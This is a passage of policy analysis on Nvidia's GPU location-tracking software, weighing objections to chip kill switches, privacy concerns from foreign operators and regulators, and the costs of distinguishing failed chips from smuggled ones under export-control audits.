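In August 2025, Nvidia argued that building kill switches or backdoors into its chips would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). This is a strong objection to a remote off switch, but a weaker one to a tool that only reports, such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia could not use Fleet Intelligence to switch off a smuggled chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. Nvidia also publishes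 the code of the program that operators install, so they can check what it sends.

The tool raises a privacy problem even if it is secure. Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025) reports that Chinese regulators have asked Nvidia whether location checks could become a form of monitoring. A cloud company in Malaysia or Brazil might worry that data on how busy its processors are would show how well its business is doing to Nvidia, which also invests in some of the company's competitors.

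CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, replies that the bill would leave location data with companies, which would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This does not fully address the worry about Nvidia's own tool, because BIS audits already use its records. Nvidia could reduce the concern by sending auditors only each chip's identity and location, not how busy it is.

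The cost of the software seems modest. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a signal-timing system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, about as much as 30 GPUs at the price Megaspeed reportedly paid. Investigating the results could cost much more. At the failure rate Meta reported, an operator with 2,000 H100s would have about four processor or memory faults a week, and some of the faulty chips would stop replying. BIS would need good repair records from the operator to tell a broken chip from a stolen one.
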